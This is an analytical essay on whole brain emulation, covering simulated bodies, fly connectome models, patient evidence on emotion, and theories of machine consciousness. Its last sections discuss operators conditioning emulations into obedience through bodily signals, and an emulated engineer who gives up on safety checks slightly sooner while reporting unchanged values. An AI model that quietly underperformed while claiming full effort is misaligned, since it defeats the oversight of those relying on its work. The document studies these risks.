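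Suppose, with numbers invented for simplicity, that normal average blood pressure is 100 mmHg and something raises it to 110 while the heart is beating 70 times a minute. Each extra beat per minute adds 1 mmHg. Once a second, the brainstem measures the pressure and changes the heart rate enough to correct half the error.

The first error is 10, so the heart rate drops by 5 to 65, and pressure falls to 105. The next error is 5, so the rate drops by 2.5 and pressure falls to 102.5. Within four seconds, pressure is almost back to normal. The table shows the pressure, in mmHg, if the reading arrives late or never changes.

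| Seconds | Working loop | Reading 1 second late | Reading 3 seconds late | Reading frozen at 100 | Reading frozen at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 101 | 98 | 105 | 110 | 90 |
| 8 | 100 | 101 | 88 | 110 | 70 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 50 |

If the blood pressure reading is frozen at the normal value, the brainstem makes no correction and the pressure stays too high. If it is frozen only 10 mmHg above normal, the brainstem lowers the heart rate by another 5 beats per minute every second, and the heart stops after 14 seconds. This exaggerates the danger, because a real brainstem can't slow the heart without limit. Still, a small constant error can drive a healthy circuit to its limit. An emulation without a heart couldn't suffer cardiac arrest, but its brainstem might keep sending its strongest calming signal, with unknown effects on the rest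 of the brain.

A one-second delay does little harm in this example. With a three-second delay, the brainstem keeps slowing the heart after pressure has returned to normal, then overcorrects in the other direction. Pressure falls to about 88, climbs to 115 after 15 seconds, and the swings keep growing.

Such a delay could arise if the brain model ran more slowly than the body model. If the brain ran at a tenth of normal speed and the body at full speed, a normal delay of 0.3 seconds would become three seconds of body time. Builders could avoid this by slowing the simulated organs to match, but they could not slow the physical world around a robot.

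A simplified body could run this loop with a few equations, as the example does. But removing every delay would also be unfaithful, because healthy people's blood pressure rises and falls slightly about every ten seconds, and physiologists often attribute this to the slow sympathetic part of the reflex.

### Fly brains in simulated bodies

The most complete attempts to join a brain model to a body use fruit flies, because researchers have mapped nearly all the connections in a fly's nervous system. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that the company linked a published model of about 140,000 brain neurons to a published virtual body with 87 joints.

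This fly can taste sugar and feel virtual dust on its antennae. Its eyes also send signals to the brain, but these have little effect on its behaviour so far. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which Eon Systems acknowledges may be too slow for some behaviours. A few of the brain's output neurons set the fly's speed and direction, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

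Walking in a simulated body is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a simulated fly body to a model of a worm's nervous system, which has about 300 neurons. The team trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Eon's Philip Shiu agreed that his company's fly was not a full copy.

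In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did not train their network. They included the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and used fixed rules to connect the network to the body. Their fly could sense odours and approaching objects. It reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas, compared with 18% when they shuffled the network's connections.

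They also replayed the leg commands from earlier runs in a body that started 30 degrees off its original heading. With no feedback to correct its course, the fly reached only 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when it started from the same position with its senses working. Giving a brain emulation a recording of the body's signals would also break the feedback loop, because the signals would not respond to the emulation's commands.

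The comparison with the shuffled network is less informative. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this model and found that a hand-written rule steered the fly according to which side smelled stronger. The network supplied only one number, for how attractive the odour was. Without the rule, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. When Muñoz Arias fixed the number at a positive value, flies with shuffled connections found about as many sources as the intact fly. Minnick and colleagues had themselves noted that their results did not show that the network computed which way to turn.

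Builders of a human emulation could make the same mistake. If the simulated heart regulated blood pressure on its own, the pressure would look normal even if the copied brainstem were doing nothing useful.

Muñoz Arias's own model gives the body many more senses, including joint position, load on the legs, taste, smell, vision, touch on the head, movement of the antennae and, in flight, rotation. He replaced the leg muscles with various motors and artificial muscles, using the nervous systems of one female and one male fly. A reflex that resists a push on a leg still worked in 39 of 40 combinations. But neither fly could coordinate six legs or stay upright without an added controller. With that controller, walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, depending on the type of motor or muscle.

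A crude body may be enough for some functions and misleading for others. Researchers could test this by running the same brain model in several bodies and seeing which behaviours change. They would also need to check the size of the simulation's time steps. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, one of Muñoz Arias's motors seemed to make the simulated fly drift sideways, but the drift was a calculation error.

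### A fly that never gets hungry

None of these three models gives the fly a working sense of hunger. Eon says that its model largely lacks hormonal changes and internal states, although real flies respond differently to the same food depending on whether they are hungry. Minnick and colleagues found that water alone did not make their model extend its mouthparts, but water does make a thirsty fly extend them. Muñoz Arias tracks the energy each motor uses, but he describes no sense that would signal the fly's remaining energy to the brain.

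Adding a basic version of hunger seems feasible. In real flies, four brain cells respond to a hunger-related hormone and to the concentration of the body fluid, and they shift the fly's appetite between sugar and water. A simulated body could supply both values. But these cells work partly through slow chemical signals, which the current models leave out, so the simulated brain might not respond properly even to correct values.

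Some models now learn, but not from the needs of a body. Minnick and colleagues taught their model fly to avoid an odour by imposing a punishment signal on the connections involved, rather than having the network's own dopamine cells produce it. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds odour learning to a brain model of 139,248 neurons. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller that moves a simulated body.

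### Simulating human physiology

Models of human bodies are more advanced than models of human brains, but researchers mostly build them for purposes other than brain emulation. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of body models, lists human simulations for studying walking, rehabilitation and the effects of disease on movement. According to the review, body models in general often use rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. An emulation could use such a model to walk and still receive no signals from its stomach.

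Other programs simulate the organs. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that fairly simple models could reproduce blood oxygen accurately, and suggested similar models for nutrients and hormones. HumMod, BioGears and Pulse now simulate circulation, breathing, kidney function and some hormones together, mainly for research and medical training. They could provide much of a simplified body that reacts, for example through changes in blood pressure and chemistry.

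These simulators represent the brain's control of the body with a few equations, including one for the baroreflex. Builders would have to remove those equations and let the emulated brainstem take over that control. They would also have to convert values such as a blood pressure of 110 mmHg into the firing of individual nerve fibres, and the brain's outgoing signals into changes in the heart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest checking such a body model against recordings of normal activity along the nerves and spinal cord. To test the model's reactions as well as its resting signals, researchers would need recordings from people who were exercising, eating or frightened.

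## Would an emulation with a missing or simulated body keep human feelings and values?

Many people with severe spinal cord injuries still feel fear and joy, make sensible choices and love the same people as before. It is tempting to conclude that a brain emulation could also do without much of its body. The argument has two premises:

1. People who lose much of their bodily feedback keep most of their feelings, choices and attachments.
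2. An emulation with a missing or simulated body would lose bodily feedback in a comparable way.

If both premises are true, the emulation should keep most of its feelings, choices and attachments too. The first is roughly true. The second is false for an emulation with no bodily input, but may be close to the truth for one with a simplified body that reacts to its brain. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the brain model is accurate and that software can feel anything at all, neither of which evidence from patients can support.

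### Are emulations like patients?

The evidence for the first premise is strongest for choices. People with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck and people with pure autonomic failure both learned to avoid the bad decks in the Iowa card game. The evidence for feelings is good but imprecise. Even the best picture study could have missed a one-quarter loss of feeling, and Hohmann's veterans are still an exception. The premise may not hold for drive, because researchers have hardly tested how hard such patients will work for a reward.

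Locked-in syndrome is weaker evidence for the premise than it seems. The man with ALS who used electrodes in his motor cortex to tell his son he loved him clearly still had that attachment. But his body was probably still sending his brain most of its usual signals. His case is evidence that love can survive the loss of movement, but it doesn't show whether love can survive the loss of those signals.

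The second premise has a more serious problem, because no patient has lost every signal from the body. Someone with a complete neck injury still has the vagus nerve and hormones in the blood. We also can't add up the results from different groups of patients, because if two routes can each do the same job, losing either one does little harm but losing both may do severe harm. Sensing the heartbeat seems to work this way. Roger, who had lost most of his insula, stopped feeling his heart only when researchers also numbed his skin.

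Patients also have a brainstem that still regulates a body. It adjusts their breathing to the carbon dioxide in their blood and gets a response within seconds. In an emulation without a body, the same circuits would send commands and get no response. Patients also need food, warmth and protection from pressure sores, so they have things to want and avoid every day, even if they can't feel all of these needs.

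Most of the patients in these studies had also lived with their injuries for months or years, while an emulation would lose its body the moment it started running. It could adapt only if the model included the slow changes through which brains learn and rewire themselves. With those changes included, an emulation running at ten times normal speed would go through six months of adaptation in about 18 days. Builders could then save the adapted version and start every later copy from it. If they always restarted from the original scan, each copy would go through the initial shock again.

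In other ways, the emulation would be better off than a patient. It would be a copy of an adult brain that had already learned what fear and hunger feel like, so the developmental claim gives no reason to expect it to lack emotions. Surgeons can't reconnect a severed spinal cord, but the emulation's builders could switch a missing signal back on and ask it what had changed. It also need not be paralysed or in pain, though it might grieve for its old life.

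### A body is easier to replace than brain chemistry

The brain model may be a bigger problem than the body. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) treats the objection that minds need bodies as a small obstacle, because anyone who could copy a whole brain could presumably also give it inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with.

He is more worried about copies based only on a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Such a map leaves out serotonin, dopamine, many other signalling molecules, and hormones from the adrenal and sex glands. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the map. Even in a tiny worm, these chemicals affect every neuron and connection. A connectome might therefore preserve someone's memories but not their moods or motivation.

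Evidence from patients offers no reassurance here, because a spinal injury leaves the brain's own dopamine system in place.

Mandelbaum argues that emulations without motivation would do nothing on their own. They might not even have beliefs, if beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to cause action. He is right that a wiring map is not enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom's plan allows for chemical detail where it is needed. He replies that each added level of detail makes emulation harder to achieve. A partly accurate emulation is also possible, and it might resemble a person with apathy, answering questions sensibly but rarely doing anything unprompted.

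### What would each kind of body do?

The table gives predictions for what an emulation with each of the four kinds of body would report and do, assuming an accurate brain model. The predictions leave open whether it would feel anything. Nobody has tested them on an emulation. "Supported" means people with roughly the same signals show the effect. "Extrapolated" means the evidence comes from animals, or from people in a less similar condition. "Unknown" means the evidence does not favour any answer.

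| Body | Emotional intensity | Mood | Drive | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No body input | Less bodily feeling in fear and anger: extrapolated. Weaker emotion overall: unknown | Calm, flat or distressed: unknown | Less effort for rewards: extrapolated | Old attachments last at first: extrapolated. Effect after years: unknown |
| Constant or recorded input | Alarm if a signal wrongly indicates danger: extrapolated. Effect of steady, healthy signals: unknown | Effect of steady or recorded signals: unknown | Hunger and fullness unrelated to eating: extrapolated | Old attachments last at first: extrapolated. New likings for the wrong things: extrapolated |
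| Simplified body that reacts | Close to normal: supported | Close to normal if the chemistry is right: extrapolated | Sensible choices: supported. Normal effort: unknown | Old attachments last: supported |
| Full physiological simulation | Normal: supported | Normal: supported | Normal: supported | Old attachments last: supported |

The safest prediction for an emulation with no bodily input is that its fear and anger would have less bodily feeling, like C. N.'s "thinking mad". It is unknown whether they would also be weaker, since researchers disagree about that even for neck injuries, which remove much less bodily feedback. The as-if body loop might make up for the missing signals, at least while the brain's memory of them is fresh.

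The effect on mood is even harder to predict. Losing the body's aches might be a relief, but the lack of bodily signals might cause the problems that people develop under sensory deprivation. The prediction about effort comes from the mice without vagal signals from the gut. An emulation might still prefer talking to a friend over watching a film, but stop trying if the friend was hard to reach.

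Constant or recorded bodily input could be worse than no input. If the carbon dioxide signal were set too high, an emulation might panic as the women with damaged amygdalas did, and breathing faster would not lower it. A constant signal of a calm body might instead weaken fear, though prediction theories are also compatible with normal fear.

A recording of bodily signals might also change what an emulation likes. Mice came to prefer the place where researchers had stimulated the vagal neurons from their gut. If the recording includes lunch, and its signals of nourishment always arrive while the emulation is reading its morning messages, the emulation might come to love reading messages without knowing why. The racing heartbeat from a recorded sprint might similarly arrive during a difficult decision. In mice, an artificially racing heart increased caution only where there was some danger,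 so an emulation might seem normal in conversation and become timid only when something was at stake.

A simplified simulated body that reacts is the closest match to the patients' condition. The signals that people with neck injuries still receive seem to be enough for fairly normal emotion and good choices. But those signals come from real organs, while a crude simulation could send wrong ones. The predictions in the table therefore apply only if the simulated body is incomplete but accurate. Builders who can't simulate the stomach well may do better to leave out some of its signals than to guess at them.

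If a full physiological simulation gives the brain everything it would have received in a living person, and the model of the brain is accurate, the emulation should behave like that person, almost by definition. It would presumably also get ill and age unless someone chose to prevent it, and a life without illness or ageing might slowly change what it cares about.

### Does an emulation that acts as if it cares feel anything?

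An emulation of a woman named Ruth might ask about her daughter every morning, save money for her and say she loves her. Ruth's attachment would have survived in her behavior, but whether she feels any love is a separate question.

Even people can behave emotionally without the matching feeling, as A. J.'s cold shouting shows. But doctors can ask patients what they feel, and have good reason to believe the answers because the patients are living humans like themselves. With Ruth, it is also uncertain whether she experiences anything at all when she answers.

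Damasio, who ties feeling closely to the body, considers in *Descartes' Error* a brain without a body that receives realistic signals through its cut nerves (quoted at length in Thompson and Cosmelli, 2011, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*). He suspects that it would have "some mind". But he says the signals would amount to a substitute body, so the experiment would confirm that a normal mind needs bodily input. He also doubts that anyone could match the signals to the states that a brain produces in its own body when it evaluates a situation.

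The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that this is inconsistent, because the mind should be normal if the signals are exactly right, and the experiment can't take place if nobody can get them right. Thompson and Cosmelli replied on Damasio's behalf that identical signals do not guarantee identical brain states, because the brain is active on its own, is very sensitive to small differences, and receives signals that mostly result from its own earlier activity.

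That is a good reason to expect trouble from a recording, which can't respond to what the brain has just done, but it is a weaker objection to a simulated body that reacts. Nobody's brain receives exactly the same signals on two days, yet people have normal minds on both. A simulated body presumably needs to respond in the normal way, but doesn't need to reproduce one particular history of signals.

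### The view that feeling requires a living body

Thompson and Cosmelli go further than Damasio by asking what it would take to keep a real brain alive in a vat. The brain would need a fluid to float in, a pump, a blood supply that increases in each region as the neurons there become more active, and some way to replace oxygen and sugar and remove waste. Much of this equipment would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment, so no outside operator could run it from a fixed plan. For normal perception, the brain would also need sense organs and a way to move them, and a vat that supplied all of this would be a body.

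They conclude that the smallest system capable of consciousness is probably a whole organism. In their view, a brain without a body would not have experiences even if it went through all its usual states, just as a stomach outside a body would not digest food.

The engineering argument is convincing about living brains, but only part of it applies to software. Simulated neurons don't need a pump to keep them alive, but they still need feedback that responds to them, which a simulated body could provide. Thompson and Cosmelli define a body by its organisation rather than its material, which leaves some room for an artificial one. But such a body has to sustain itself, and Ruth is kept running by the data centre's power supply, not by a simulated heart.

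The philosopher Ned Block objects more generally that the body may cause experiences by affecting the brain, without being part of what an experience is. Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, adds that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost, while damage to the relevant part of the brain removes feeling from a healthy limb. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that these cases all involve people who are already conscious. The cases may explain why someone feels pain in the hand and not the foot, but not why that person is conscious at all. This is a fair point, but it leaves open whether the body is part of the explanation.

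Seth's prediction theory seems to allow emotion to continue when bodily signals stop, but he doubts that software could have feelings even if all the signals were perfect. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he distinguishes simulating a process from carrying it out. For example, a computer that simulates a storm does not get wet. A simulation of a brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which he thinks people assume too easily.

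His positive argument starts from emotion. He thinks emotions feel good or bad because the brain predicts the body's signals mainly to control the body and keep it alive. Cells also keep themselves alive by constantly rebuilding themselves, and some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. If feeling depends on this self-maintenance, adding detail to a simulated body wouldn't give an emulation feelings, because nothing in that body would be alive. A robot that had to protect its parts and manage its battery would have real needs, but it would not produce its own parts as a cell does.

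Seth says his case may be "wrong altogether". He accepts that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be enough too. Even if consciousness depends on biology, it may not always need a body, and he mentions clumps of lab-grown brain cells as a possible test.

Others doubt that Seth has found the property that matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it is often unclear what living things have that computers lack, or why it should matter. Emotions help to keep people alive, but a trait can keep working after the purpose it evolved for is gone. For example, people still enjoy sugar when they have plenty to eat.

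### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a perfect copy of a brain in which a computer element reproduces the inputs and outputs of each neuron. The copy also includes any other parts of the brain that matter and is connected to artificial eyes, limbs and a body, which may be virtual, so his argument does not defend minds without bodies.

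He supports the view by imagining that someone's neurons are replaced one at a time. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before and goes on saying that she is conscious. There are three possibilities:

- **Her consciousness vanishes suddenly.** One tiny part would then make the difference between a full mental life and none, which seems very unlikely.
- **It fades gradually.** Halfway through, she would have only dim experiences but insist that they were as vivid as ever. She would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about her own mind.
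- **It stays the same.** Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible possibility.

If he is right, a simulated brain would be conscious, just as a simulated computer is still a computer, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. He also points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so it would be no more mysterious for silicon to produce it.

Seth objects that perfect replacements may be impossible. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in a vast number of places. If the replacements worked slightly differently, her behaviour would change, and it would not be strange if her experience changed too. Chalmers assumes exact replacements are possible to ask whether the result would be conscious, so this objection matters more for real emulations than for his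 argument. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* questions the argument itself. Hauskeller's *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading* (2012) finds little reason to think even an exact functional copy would have similar experiences.

Emotion may be the hardest case for the fading step in Chalmers's argument, because people are poor judges of how strongly they feel. Some of Bermond's patients, for example, changed their answers after a short conversation. It would not be very strange if someone lost a third of her fear and said that nothing had changed. Chalmers needs to rule out the much stranger possibility that she could lose all experience without noticing.

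The reply is more persuasive about the body than about the brain. Suppose that doctors replaced someone's heart, then her stomach, then her glands, with devices that sent her brain exactly the same signals. Few people would expect her to stop feeling. If she would still feel, her emotions probably need only the signals from those organs, and a simulation could in principle supply them. Thompson and Cosmelli could answer that she still has a living brain, which an emulation does not. Every patient in the studies also has a living brain, so the patient evidence can't settle this disagreement.

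### Changes that a person would stand by

An emulation's values would probably change somewhat even if the emulation worked correctly. Suppose Ruth ran marathons and cooked for her family before she was emulated. In a simple virtual body that never gets tired or hungry, she loses interest in both and takes up the piano. She understands why her priorities have changed and is glad they did. This is not obviously a loss, and many people with disabilities change their priorities similarly.

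Suppose that a programming error keeps her simulated carbon dioxide slightly too high. She becomes uneasy around strangers, stops seeing her friends and decides that loyalty is overrated. She may give thoughtful reasons for these changes, but they are mostly caused by the error. A technician could discover this distortion of her feelings and values only by looking at her body settings.

One way to check whether a change in Ruth is a distortion is to explain its cause to her and ask whether she still stands by the change. She might learn that she gave up cooking because she no longer gets hungry, and still feel no need to take it up again. If she learns that she turned against her friends because of a faulty gas reading, she will probably want the fault fixed. Another check is to correct the input and wait. If her affection for her friends returns and she is relieved, the change was probably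 a distortion.

Neither check is perfect. A fault that reduces drive may also make someone content to have less of it, so her approval might be a result of the fault. A habit may also last after its cause has gone, as a fear of dogs can remain after a bite has healed. It is better to ask her after she has spent time with both settings, and without rewarding a particular answer.

Even then, there may be no neutral body from which to judge. Hunger, pain and hormones also influence what ordinary people want, and few people would say that someone's true values are the ones they have when hungry. A copy of Ruth with a full human body might be horrified by her indifference to food, while Ruth might find the copy's cravings a nuisance. If both had experienced the alternative and still disagreed, it would be hard to say which of them had kept Ruth's real values. Surveys did not resolve the same problem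 in the dispute about people who adapt to locked-in syndrome.

### Normal answers and altered drives

People who hope to use emulations as trusted thinkers would probably interview them first. Interviews are good for finding lost memories or changed opinions, but an interviewer could easily miss a change in drive. In Neuser and colleagues' experiment, vagus nerve stimulation made people build up effort about 5% faster without changing how much they said they wanted the rewards.

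Suppose an emulated engineer is checking a complicated design for dangerous faults. She says that safety matters to her as much as ever, and she believes it. She finds the obvious faults, but she gives up a little sooner than the original engineer would have on the long, dull searches needed to find the worst one. An interview about her values would not reveal this difference.

Her employers would need to test how she acts when work is tedious, when rewards are slow and when there is some risk. They could compare the results with records of the original person doing similar tasks before the scan. A 5% change would be hard to see in one person's work, because people's work varies more than that from day to day.

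Experiments on emulations could use much more closely matched groups than any study of spinal patients. Researchers could start many copies from the same saved state, give half of them a different heartbeat or fullness signal, and set them all the same task. The copies would start with the same memories, personality and mood, so any consistent difference between the groups would have to come from the changed signal. But if the copies can feel, some of these tests would be cruel, especially those with signals of suffocation or pain.

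If the copies differed, researchers would learn which settings matter, but they would still need good records of the living person to tell which copy is more like the original. Inspecting the software directly might also help, once someone had worked out which patterns of activity correspond to effort or fear.

### Who controls the body?

If a simulated body can affect motivation by accident, an operator could also use it to change motivation deliberately. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, considers an economy in which investors own emulated workers. Bostrom expects owners could easily adjust how good or bad the workers feel, using the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so it would be a mistake to judge the workers' happiness from their surroundings. Owners seeking profit would choose whichever mood made the workers most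 productive.

That mood might be joyful eagerness, in which case the workers could have wonderful lives, or it might be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Bostrom imagines someone running as fast as she can on a steep treadmill. Her next break is 49 years away and will also be her death. He doesn't predict this, but says nobody knows enough to rule it out.

An operator could control an emulation by changing its simulated body, which would be less obvious than editing its brain. The operator could turn off tiredness, keep the heart slow during dangerous work or make rest feel like hunger. A false feeling of suffocation would probably be a powerful means of control, and vagus nerve stimulation a weak one. Bodily signals can make someone afraid or eager, but they carry no information about politics or friendship, so a single adjustment is unlikely to give an emulation a new cause to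 believe in.

Repeated adjustments could have lasting effects. An operator who caused nausea each time an emulation thought about refusing an order might teach it to stop thinking about refusal. The operator could then return all the settings to normal, and the emulation might describe its obedience as a matter of principle. This extrapolates from simple fear conditioning, and a thoughtful emulation might notice the pattern and resist. But the operator could erase its memory of the training sessions or try again with a fresh copy.

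Values could also change without anyone planning it. An owner might run a hundred copies with slightly different bodies, keep the one that finishes the most work and delete the rest. After several rounds, the survivors might care about little except work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes pressures that would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups could increase the risk of overriding human values, but might also help solve global coordination problems.

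Some adjustments to an emulation's body should be allowed. If an emulation reports that it is suffocating, someone should be able to fix the reading at once, and it may reasonably ask for relief from pain or insomnia. But it matters who can change the settings and whether the emulation knows. A locked-in patient depends on carers for almost everything, but they can't alter his hunger or fear by changing a setting. An emulation could have the right to see a permanent record of every change to its body. Bostrom suggests that someone should be able to intervene if things go badly, and that emulations might need a way to end lives that had become worse than death.

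These protections may conflict with efforts to keep others safe from emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers need to avoid both creating systems with dangerous aims and mistreating systems that deserve moral concern. If an emulation became violent, its operators might want to calm it through its body, much as doctors sedate a dangerous patient. But they could also use this control to calm an emulation that had a legitimate complaint.

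Asking for consent does not fully solve the problem, because an operator could adjust the body until the emulation agreed. Ruth could set limits before her brain is scanned, but she can't know what her emulation will come to want. It would be fairer to restore the settings she chose for herself, give her time to recover from the ones they replace, and only then ask whether she accepts the change.
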